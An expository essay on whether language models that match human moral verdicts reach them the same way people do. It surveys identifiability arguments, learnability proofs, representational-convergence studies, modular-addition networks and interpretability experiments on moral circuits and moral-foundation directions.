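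Take any theory on which a person encodes what they see (E), transforms the result (T) and responds (R). Choose another format for the representations and a function f that translates every representation from the old format into the new one, with an inverse f⁻¹ that translates it back. Someone can then build a rival theory that encodes things in the new format, translates back and forth to carry out the transformation, and translates back again to respond. Reading from right to left, the rival's steps are

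(R f⁻¹) (f T f⁻¹) (f E) = R T E

because each translation cancels the one next to it. The two theories predict the same response to everything.

A simple system for making moral judgments might score how bad an act is from 0 to 10, add 2 if the harm is a means to an end, and call the act wrong if the total is above 5. Another might score how acceptable the act is, subtract 2 if the harm is a means to an end, and call the act wrong if the total is below 5. If the second system's starting score is always 10 minus the first's, the two will always give the same verdict.

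Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that psychologists can demand more of a theory than correct responses. A system that translated back and forth would need extra steps, which should take time. Each step in the rival theory also comes from the original, so the rival doesn't independently explain why some tasks are harder than others. Pylyshyn wanted theories to derive such differences from the mind's basic operations.

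His reply succeeds against rivals that need laborious translation. It doesn't help distinguish the two moral scores, since subtracting 2 takes no longer than adding 2. But the difference between those two systems probably doesn't matter, because each is little more than a relabeling of the other.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) objected that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. In the trolley example, no such function connects the rule and the weighted sum, because the rule rounds the degree of consent and the original number, which the weighted sum keeps, can't be recovered. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

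Response times also need interpretation. *Theories of Mental Representation* describes how Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues timed people as they scanned mental images. People took longer to move their attention between places that were farther apart on an imagined map, as they would if they were using something like a picture. Pylyshyn suspected that the participants knew how long it takes to look across a real map and were re-creating that experience. If so, the times reflected their beliefs about looking rather than the format of their representations.

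### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should hit, collected roughly forty million decisions from people in more than two hundred countries. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) calls it the largest public dataset on human moral judgment. That makes it a good test of whether a large number of cases is enough to reveal how people reach their verdicts.

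Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths explain in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) that narrowing the explanations is hard because researchers don't know in advance which features of a dilemma matter or how they combine. A simple coding of the dilemmas gives more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions, and the data allow interactions among as many as forty features. Forty yes-or-no features would make about 10¹² combinations, so forty million decisions could cover at most 0.004 percent of them.

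Researchers usually improve a model by looking at where its predictions differ most from the data. With so many dilemmas, however, many of the largest differences are noise. Suppose a model predicts that 70 percent of people will save the pedestrians in some dilemma, and all three people who saw it did. Even if the model is right, this would happen 34 percent of the time, so there may be nothing to explain.

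Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the decisions and compared the simple model's predictions with the network's instead. If the network also predicts 70 percent, the simple model is probably fine. If the network predicts 95 percent, it has presumably learned a pattern from similar dilemmas that the simple model lacks. The researchers look for that pattern, add it to the simple model and repeat the comparison.

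Researchers began with a model in which people add up the value of the lives at stake, and found that it improved when they included principles about groups, such as those defined by age or sex. The method also led them to patterns that they confirmed with new participants. For example, people held adults more responsible than children for crossing the road illegally, and their usual preference for humans over animals weakened when the human was a criminal.

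These findings show which features affect people's verdicts and when one feature changes the effect of another, and a small study would probably have missed them. But a system could reproduce the exception for children by applying a rule, by giving extra weight to the combination of "adult" and "illegal", or by comparing the dilemma with similar ones it has stored. The neural network predicted people's decisions better than the simple model did, and nobody took that as evidence that people decide the way the network does.

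### Is the learning problem too hard?

The difficulty so far has been that too many procedures fit the same verdicts. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) contains a proof that, if its interpretation were correct, would raise an earlier problem, since no system could feasibly learn anything close to people's verdict function from examples. Published matches would then be artifacts of easy tests.

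They imagine an engineer with perfect data on human behavior and any learning method, present or future. Each piece of data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does what a person might do slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of possible behaviors and Bₛ contains the human-like ones in situation s, the program must satisfy

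Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation, and ε(n) must be at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. This requirement is very weak. If there are two possible verdicts, n = 100 and d = 2, giving the human-like verdict 50.01 percent of the time would be enough. The engineer also doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that is not negligible.

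The proof shows that an efficient solution would also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. (An algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.) Someone receives strings of bits labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program gets every label right or no program that short does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which is true. The engineer could do this easily by running the learning method on the labeled strings, testing the program it produces on fresh strings, and repeating this several times. If the best program beats chance, a perfect one exists.

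Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning programs is NP-hard. An efficient method for it, even a randomized one, would therefore yield an efficient method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Van Rooij and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that at least one problem in NP has no such method (NP ⊄ BPP). Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

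The main objection is that Perfect-vs-Chance allows any distribution of labeled strings that someone can sample, whereas human behavior is one particular, highly structured distribution. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that every step of the proof would still hold if "human behavior" were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. They succeeded because their design suits the patterns found in images, although it would not help with arbitrary data.

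In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy writes that the proof establishes only that some functions are unlearnable under standard assumptions. Someone might defend the proof by arguing that people can follow arbitrary instructions, so their behavior includes functions that are arbitrarily hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory, and that anyone can make a learning problem impossible by selecting the hard part. For example, no method can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that is no reason to think ordinary conversation is unlearnable.

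This objection seems right. Language models already do far better than chance on newly written moral vignettes. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that their theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success with one-sentence vignettes doesn't refute it. But then the theorem doesn't count against the published matches either, unless someone shows that people's moral verdicts are among the hard cases.

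Guerzhoy also argues, more speculatively, that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either nature produced them through an astronomically improbable event or the usual assumptions about complexity are false. This dilemma is avoidable because evolution had to produce only one kind of creature and did not do so by learning from samples of human behavior. Its success therefore has little bearing on a theorem about learning every distribution.

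Results from 2026 leave the proof's assumption standing, though at first sight one of them threatens it. In October, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a problem in NP called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI's algorithm needs only about

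2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, multiplied by a power of the formula's size. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

An efficient algorithm would need an exponent that grows only as fast as log n. For a million variables, log n is about 20 (in base 2), while n log log n / √log n is about 970,000. So 3-SAT is easier than most computer scientists believed, but as far as anyone knows, it still has no efficient algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could hold.

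Hirahara and Nanashima proved a result closer to learning in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*. They showed that problems in NP are hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to approximate the length of the shortest program that predicts data about as well as possible. This goes beyond the worst case, as critics of the 2024 proof would want. But the average is still taken over some distribution that makes the problem hard, and nobody has shown that human moral verdicts come from such a distribution.

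Psychologists also face this difficulty. In a 2021 paper, Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij modeled the task of inferring a cognitive process from observed behavior. According to *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), their results show that no algorithm solves the task in general if explanations can be any length, and that the task is NP-hard if their length is limited. These results again cover the worst case. A psychologist with three plausible procedures only needs to compare them, but the theorems are a reason to doubt that any general method will supply the right candidates.

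Van Rooij and colleagues also use complexity much less controversially, to reject theories that fit the data but require too much computation. Suppose a theory held that people compare every combination of 40 considerations before judging a dilemma. That would take about 10¹² comparisons, so the theory would be wrong however well it predicted their verdicts.

### Which evidence removes which rivals

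The following kinds of evidence run roughly from the easiest to obtain to the hardest.

1. New vignettes of the same kind remove luck and memorized answers. They leave every procedure that generalizes in the same way.

2. Vignettes that vary a neglected feature remove the verdict functions that treat it differently. In the railway example, eight more answers would reduce the 256 functions to one.

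3. Vignettes in which features come in degrees remove either the rule that rounds or the weighted sum, whenever the two predict different verdicts. A memory that relies on the nearest stored case can still imitate the rule.

4. Vignettes in which two considerations favor the same verdict, such as congruent dilemmas, remove explanations that fit only because the considerations had been canceling each other out. The estimates still depend on which consideration takes precedence.

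5. A series of related questions removes systems with too few internal states to keep track of what came before. It leaves open what those states are made of and whether there are more of them than the task requires.

6. Response times remove procedures that need extra steps for cases people find easy, or too few for cases they find hard. They are less useful for comparing people with language models, because a standard model puts each token through the same number of layers however difficult the case is. The length of its written reasoning does vary, but a model can write at length about a verdict it would have reached anyway.

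7. Learning can remove the simple weighted sum. A researcher could try to teach a system that an act is wrong if the harm is a means without consent or a side effect with consent, and permissible otherwise. No weights on those two features can produce this pattern, so a system that learns it must be doing something else. It might only have added a third feature for the combination of the two, however, and gone on adding weights.

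8. Breakdown removes procedures that would have failed differently. As in Evans's test, verdicts that change together count against a separate memory for each vignette. Partial breakdown might even distinguish the rule from the sum. If the weight on consent gradually shrank from 2, neither verdict would change until it fell below 1, and then both would change for good. If the rule's check for consent began to fail half the time, the verdicts would switch back and forth.

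## Whether broad and difficult tasks force systems into the same mechanism

All these kinds of evidence rule out rival procedures one at a time. Listing the rivals may be unnecessary for a broad and difficult task. If only a few kinds of mechanism can perform such a task, any two systems that do it well probably use similar mechanisms.

### The contravariance principle

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins defended this idea in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). They call task A harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. The set of systems that can do a task therefore shrinks as the task gets harder, which they call the *contravariance principle*.

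Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories. Two systems that can do the harder task are therefore more likely to share the parts that matter for it. Cao and Yamins compare this to fins, which evolved separately in several lineages and look alike in the ways that help an animal swim.

Networks trained to recognize objects resemble the primate visual system to some extent. Their early layers best predict activity in early visual areas, and their later layers in later areas. Networks that are better at recognizing objects also tend to predict brain activity better.

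Cao and Yamins would rather begin experiments with the difficult, realistic version of a task. Scientists often study a simplified version first, but it may have many dissimilar solutions. By this reasoning, the eight trolley vignettes are a poor place to look for shared mechanisms.

They admit that the principle is a tautology, and it doesn't guarantee that the solutions left in a smaller set are similar. Suppose an examiner asks for the products of larger and larger numbers. Anyone relying on a memorized multiplication table soon fails, but long multiplication and the method of halving and doubling both keep passing, because both always give the right answer. A harder test can separate these two methods only if it requires something besides correct answers, such as staying within a limit on time or memory.

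Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, close part of this gap with a limit on size. They compare two networks with similar layered designs that solve the same task. Two layers match loosely if some linear formula converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. They match strictly if each unit in one corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. If the networks match loosely at two successive layers, the share of units that match strictly in the earlier layer is at least

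m / d

where d is the number of units in that layer of one of the networks, and m is the smallest number that any network of that design would have to use to solve the task. If a task requires 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80 percent of them match one to one. If the layer has 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 8 percent.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that when two networks are minimal, meaning they have no spare parts, and the task is hard enough, a loose match at the last layer spreads back through all the earlier ones. They conclude that performance on a hard task can ultimately force a match between individual units. This result comes closest to proving premise 3, the step from the same verdicts to the same process. But brains and large language models are unlikely to be minimal for moral judgment, since both do many other things, and the two don't share a layered design.

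### Do capable networks come to represent things alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues made a similar argument about breadth in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They reasoned that fewer representations work well enough for a large set of tasks than for a small one, so networks should become more alike as developers train them to do more. They also expected larger networks to be better at finding the best representation and to favor simple ones more strongly. They conjectured that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

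Testing this requires a way to compare networks whose internal numbers mean different things. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which a researcher can treat as a point in space. For each input, the researcher finds the nearest other inputs in each network and calculates the fraction that both networks share. If a picture has ten nearest neighbors in each network and three of them are the same, its score is 0.3. With captioned pictures, the same method can compare a vision network, which gets the pictures, with a language model, which gets the captions.

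Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also matched vision networks more closely, but the match scored at most 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Several groups have since reexamined this evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is that larger networks can represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more accidental similarity. Deeper networks also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, any of which could match by chance, and many studies report only the best one.

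The correction shuffles the pairs, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and measures the scores that arise by chance. After this correction, the trend toward similarity largely disappeared for measures of the inputs' overall arrangement. Networks still became more similar in which inputs were neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were. For ten neighbors among 1,024 pairs, the score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 would be well above chance.

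The measured agreement between networks may reflect only broad categories. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that agreement between vision and language networks collapses as the collection of pictures grows, unless the number of neighbors compared grows in proportion. A spaniel's nearest neighbors may be any other dogs in a small collection but spaniels in the same pose in a huge one, and two networks can agree about dogs without agreeing about poses. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that at least part of this collapse is due to scale, because a fixed number of neighbors covers a smaller region as the collection grows. It also finds that the trend in one overall measure keeps its direction after correction when the data are prepared as in the original study. So it is still unsettled whether networks are converging overall.

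Even a perfect similarity score would leave two problems for moral judgment. First, the rule and the weighted sum in the trolley example could use identical representations of means and consent and still combine them differently. Second, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about, since they measure only which things vary together. In human writing, acts that are wrong and acts that people *call* wrong are very nearly the same acts. An internal state that tracks one will track the other, and finding a similar state in a second language model would not show whether either state represents being wrong or being called wrong.

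Huh and colleagues mention a related limit. A picture can't easily convey a thought like "I believe in the freedom of speech", so networks that learn from pictures and networks that learn from text may not converge on the same representation of it. The same may be true of consent and promises, which are also hard to photograph.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about breadth that doesn't depend on any measure of similarity. Their agent receives a goal and the history of what has happened so far, and chooses an action. They make these assumptions:

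1. The environment has finitely many states, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other.
2. The agent has at least two actions. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that never change.
3. The agent can see the whole state, and its choices involve no randomness.
4. The agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, including goals of the form "do this series or that one". Its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

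Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Richens and colleagues describe a method that works out an estimate P̂ of every such probability from the agent's choices alone. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method therefore recovers a table of what each action is likely to do in each state, which they call a *world model*. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the method recovers P to within 0.075 from an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps. With 1,001 steps, the error is at most 0.024. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01, the possible error at 101 steps is 0.015, which is larger than P, so a capable agent may have learned almost nothing about an outcome that happens one time in a hundred.

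The method offers the agent choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. A researcher tells the agent to press it 100 times and get the door to open either at most 40 times or more than 40 times. The agent has to commit to one of these results with its first action. A capable agent commits to the likelier one, so the researcher raises the threshold until the agent switches. If it switches at about 70, the probability is about 0.7.

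Long goals are essential to this result, as Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can achieve *immediate* results perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to the conditions in its title.

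The theorem supports inferring from a system's behavior what information it has learned, but not what procedure it uses. It holds whatever the agent is made of and however it works. Block's robot, which looks up every response, would meet the theorem's conditions if its responses were good enough, and a researcher could extract the same world model from its table. Like the smallest machine in Moore's theorem, the recovered model is the same for every system with the same behavior. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

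The theorem also concerns facts, not values, because the researcher supplies the goals. A swindler who plans months ahead needs an accurate model of how people react, and so does a good friend. Giving a verdict on a vignette is a single response with nothing to achieve afterward, so it is more like pursuing an immediate goal than a long-term one.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks make it possible to check whether systems that give the same answers work in the same way. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours, it ends at 1. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to do it on a clock with 59 hours, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible problems. They described two procedures that networks seemed to have learned, both of which gave the right answer every time. On an ordinary clock, the procedures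 would work like this:

| Step | "Clock" | "Pizza" |
|---|---|---|
| Place the numbers on a circle | 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90° | 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90° |
| Combine them | Add the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30° | Find the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15° |
| Read off the answer | 30° is 1 o'clock | Midpoints on the line through 15° and 195° mean 1 o'clock |

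The last step of the pizza procedure works because all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the center. For example, 5 and 8 also add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoint lies at 195°, on the other side of the center. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

The pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the center whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 have the same midpoint as 9 and 3, although the answers are 2 and 12. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks used several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of the problems right, compared with 91.4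 percent with three circles.

A researcher who saw only the answers could not have told these networks apart. But each network scores every possible answer before choosing the one with the highest score. In the pizza network, the right answer's score depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were, while in the clock network it did not. This suggests recording how strongly a model favors its moral verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves.

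Zhong and colleagues could also change which procedure networks used by changing the networks' design. The clock procedure has to multiply numbers, which is easier for a network with *attention*, a component that adjusts how much each part of the input affects the others. As the researchers weakened attention, networks shifted to the pizza procedure.

Two later papers argue that these procedures are more alike than they look. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem makes it possible to find a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks,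 each circle similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and several circles together single out one.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied 703 trained networks and found that the supposed clock and pizza networks were nearly the same inside. A clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published contained the same disk of midpoints as a pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Networks of one other design, which received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, arranged their inputs on the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disk as a flattened version of that surface, so they think all the networks may share one solution.

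If they are right, critics of the inference from verdicts to process have lost one of their neatest examples, and the convergence is impressive because nobody designed it. How much they have lost depends on how finely the mechanisms are described. A disk and a doughnut are the same on a coarse description and different on a finer one, just as both ways of multiplying 23 by 14 are the same if described only as splitting a number into parts. Modular addition also has an exact mathematical structure that any perfect solution must respect, and nobody has found a comparable structure in people's moral verdicts.

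### The same picture from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a sharper difference between two networks. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its color, so running it on every point draws a picture. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from 15 variants, which then produced the next generation. They had no fixed target in mind and eventually arrived at a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary training to make a second network, with the same layout but random initial settings, copy that skull.

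The two pictures look identical, so the networks match on every possible input, which no study of moral verdicts could achieve. But the researchers could also display what each internal unit computes as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the units form a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the last layer.

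Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink while leaving the rest recognizable. In the copy, such changes smear the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy an "imposter".

A defender of the contravariance principle can reasonably reply that drawing one skull is an easy task, so the principle predicts many solutions. Kumar and colleagues think large models may have the same flaw. They cite GPT-3, which correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but failed all three with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This result is suggestive but weak evidence about later models, and changing the question was enough to expose the problem.

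*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reported a similar result for BERT, an earlier language model. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT on the same task and found that they performed similarly on the standard test but very differently on a harder one. Many ways of generalizing were compatible with the copies' results on the standard test, and the copies had learned different ones.

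### What would make morality a difficult task?

Labeling a few hundred vignettes right or wrong is an easy task in Cao and Yamins's sense. As with the trolley vignettes, systems that have little in common can all do it.

A demanding moral task would look more like a person's life. A system would have to notice moral problems that nobody had pointed out and foresee how an act would affect people over the following months. It would have to keep a promise that had become burdensome, give way to a good objection but not to a persistent bad one, and make amends after hurting someone, all quickly and with limited memory. Each requirement rules out systems that could pass without it. For example, the theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that a system without accurate information about how people react would fail at the longer-term parts.

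The task is hard to score, however. A photograph of a cat has a correct label, but people disagree about the correct answer to many moral problems. If the score measures agreement with people, a system can do well by predicting what they would say. If it measures how well everyone fares in the end, a system might do well with verdicts that most people reject, and success would no longer mean matching human judgment.

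Human life may not be demanding enough to force a single procedure either. In the studies by Kahane and colleagues, people who gave the same verdict on a sacrifice differed in their concern for others, though presumably all of them managed to live in the same society. If ordinary life allows several ways of judging among people, it probably allows more among systems that are not people.

### Copying the answers

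Contravariance gives a reason to expect similarity only between systems that both do the difficult task. For most of its training, a language model learns to predict text by millions of people, including liars, saints and novelists writing dialogue for murderers. No person could do this nearly as well. People learn to judge while depending on others who can help them, punish them or leave, and a language model learns from text without any of that. Both tasks are hard, but they are different. People and models share only the easy part, which is answering questions about cases. Cao and Yamins expect similar solutions only to the extent that two systems perform the same tasks with the same resources.

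The best argument for a shared mechanism is that a model can't store every verdict, and the most compact way to predict people's verdicts may be to go through the same steps they do. Huh and colleagues' suggestion that large networks prefer simple solutions supports this argument. It could well be true of some parts of moral judgment, such as checking whether someone consented. But a compact way to predict a judgment need not be the way people make it. For example, someone can learn exactly when the neighbors will complain about noise without being bothered by noise themselves.

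Kumar and colleagues' two skull-drawing networks show how a system might match another's outputs without sharing its mechanism. They compare the original Picbreeder network to a human brain and the copy to a language model trained to imitate the brain's outputs, though they call the analogy imperfect. The copy was given every correct answer but did not go through the long series of choices that produced the original, and it ended up with a different structure. A language model has far more to copy than one picture, which puts more pressure on it to find economical solutions, but nobody knows whether that pressure is enough to make it find the ones humans use.

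The case for convergence in vision rested on more than matching outputs. Evolution and engineering had reached similar solutions independently, and the similarity was in internal activity that the engineers had not trained their networks to reproduce. Language models do not reach their moral verdicts independently of people, because their training text already contains people's verdicts. Researchers could try to remove this dependence by training agents without any human writing about morality, in a simulated society where the agents needed one another's help. If those agents came to condemn roughly what people condemn, copying could not explain it, although the researchers would have to check that they had not built the answers into the rewards. For existing language models, comparable evidence would have to come from something that training did not aim to match, such as the internal states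 that lead to a verdict.

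## What looking inside a language model adds

Researchers who have a language model's parameters can record every number the network computes in reaching a verdict. They can also change any of those numbers and run the same case again, which nobody can do with a person. If applying a rule and computing a weighted sum produce different patterns of activity inside a network, researchers might be able to use such experiments to tell the two apart even where their verdicts agree.

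### Reading, copying and removing

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, for every token. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last token's final hidden state. Each layer's *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and its *neurons* transform the information already in the hidden state.

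Suppose a researcher suspects that a model tracks consent when it processes the vignettes about Ann's kidney. One way to test this is to *decode* consent from the model's hidden states. The researcher runs the model on many texts, some with consent and some without, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the hidden states alone. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the hidden states contain information about consent, but the model might not use it.

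A researcher can also *copy* activity from one run into another. Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 5 percent when Ann had agreed and 85 percent when she had not. The researcher runs the model on the second text again, but replaces the output of one attention head with that head's output from the first run. If the probability of "wrong" falls from 85 to 45 percent, copying that head's output has removed half of the difference.

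Researchers can also *remove* a component, usually by replacing its output with its average over many texts. If the model then gives nearly the same answer whether or not Ann agreed, it needed that component to respond to her agreement. Removing a component can also cause general damage to the network, so researchers compare the result with the effect of removing other components at random.

Copying or removing a component's activity tests whether that component affects the answer. The researcher changes only the component and keeps the text the same, so any change in the answer must come from that component. Decoding only shows that two things vary together.

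### Looking for moral parts

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used all three methods to find out whether models have parts specifically for moral judgment. They studied 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models completed phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". The researchers added up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "right", and subtracted those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong".

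They began with 73 pairs of moral phrases, each with a better and a worse version, and 32 descriptive pairs for comparison. They then copied the output of one head at a time to find the ten heads in each model whose effects on the two sets differed most. But a head found this way need not be responding to moral content. The phrase about the child concerns a moral matter, asks for an evaluation and contains the word "morally", and a head could be responding to any of these.

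Liga and colleagues wrote 282 new pairs to separate the possibilities. Five people rated 242 of them without knowing what the researchers expected. Based on these ratings, the researchers kept 80 moral pairs, 107 that involved some other norm and 40 that were purely descriptive. The table gives shortened examples.

| Kind of pair | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
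| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before camping | Forgetting the tent before camping |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic |
| Descriptive | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought |

They measured the ten heads' share of the total effect on each pair. If the effects of all the heads in a model add up to 0.50 and the ten account for 0.10, their share is 20 percent. Raw effects would have been misleading. In one Llama model, nearly every head had a larger effect on the original moral pairs than on the original descriptive ones, which is mostly why 442 of the 512 heads showed a significant difference between the two.

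The ten heads were not specific to morality. Their share on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other norms, averaged 1.00 when the phrase ended in "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. With "morally" present, removing the heads reduced the difference between better and worse versions by a median of 23 percent for moral pairs and 28 percent for the other norms. Liga and colleagues also tried 400 sentences from ETHICS, an existing benchmark. Removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten heads chosen at random.

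The heads play a role even when no one has done anything right or wrong. Without the word "morally", their share was the same for winning or losing a raffle as for keeping or breaking a norm. They seem to be part of a general mechanism for telling good from bad.

Other parts responded mainly to the cue word. Among them were 91 features that had seemed to separate moral from neutral phrases until the phrases' last words were swapped. These features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set.

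| Average activity of the 91 features | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral phrases | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral phrases | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Some of the researchers' findings were specific to morality, but the effects were small. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, they removed or exchanged the direction in the hidden state associated with words such as "morality". This weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the models, and weakened other preferences less or not at all. In four Llama models, removing a few hundred neurons was similarly selective when the word "morally" was absent, weakening the moral preference by 5 to 9 percent.

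Even those neurons may respond to a situation's subject matter rather than its moral content. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of situations that differed only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. Removing the neurons weakened the judgments of both situations about equally in most cases, although only neglecting the child's seatbelt is mainly a moral matter.

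The study also shows why decoding isn't enough. A classifier given the output of the ten heads could identify which of five norms a phrase involved 83 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It did equally well with the output of ten randomly chosen heads. The information was widely available in the network, but the ten heads contributed the same amount whichever norm was involved.

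Verdicts alone could not have shown any of this, since a model with separate moral machinery might give the same answers as one without it. But the results are better evidence of where the evaluation happens than of how it works. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell exactly what a head computes, and either a rule or a weighted sum could feed into the same general machinery.

The ten heads may also serve partly to produce evaluative *words*. When the models chose between the two versions by answering "A" or "B", removing these heads did more damage than every random removal in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on the other pairs. Some models may therefore use different parts to reach the same preference, depending on how the question is asked.

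### Directions for care and loyalty

Moral foundations theory divides human moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used vignettes about each foundation and, as a control, vignettes about breaches of social convention.

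To find a direction for care, they averaged the hidden states for the care vignettes, subtracted the average for a comparison set and scaled the result to a length of one. Call the result v. A new text with hidden state h then gets the score

s = v · h

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. If care vignettes average (5, 2) and vignettes about conventions average (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives v = (1, 0). A text with the hidden state (3, 7) then gets a score of 3. Researchers can also *steer* the model by adding a multiple of v to the hidden state. Adding 2v, for example, changes (3, 7) to (5, 7). Like copying and removing, steering is an intervention, so researchers can use it to test for causes.

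Yu and colleagues applied the scores to Reddit posts that people had labeled with moral foundations, giving the models the posts without the labels. The directions distinguished the foundations in line with the human labels. Models that had only learned to predict text already had this structure, and further training changed parts of it. The researchers also found sparse features linked to particular foundations. Steering with either the directions or the features shifted the models' answers predictably.

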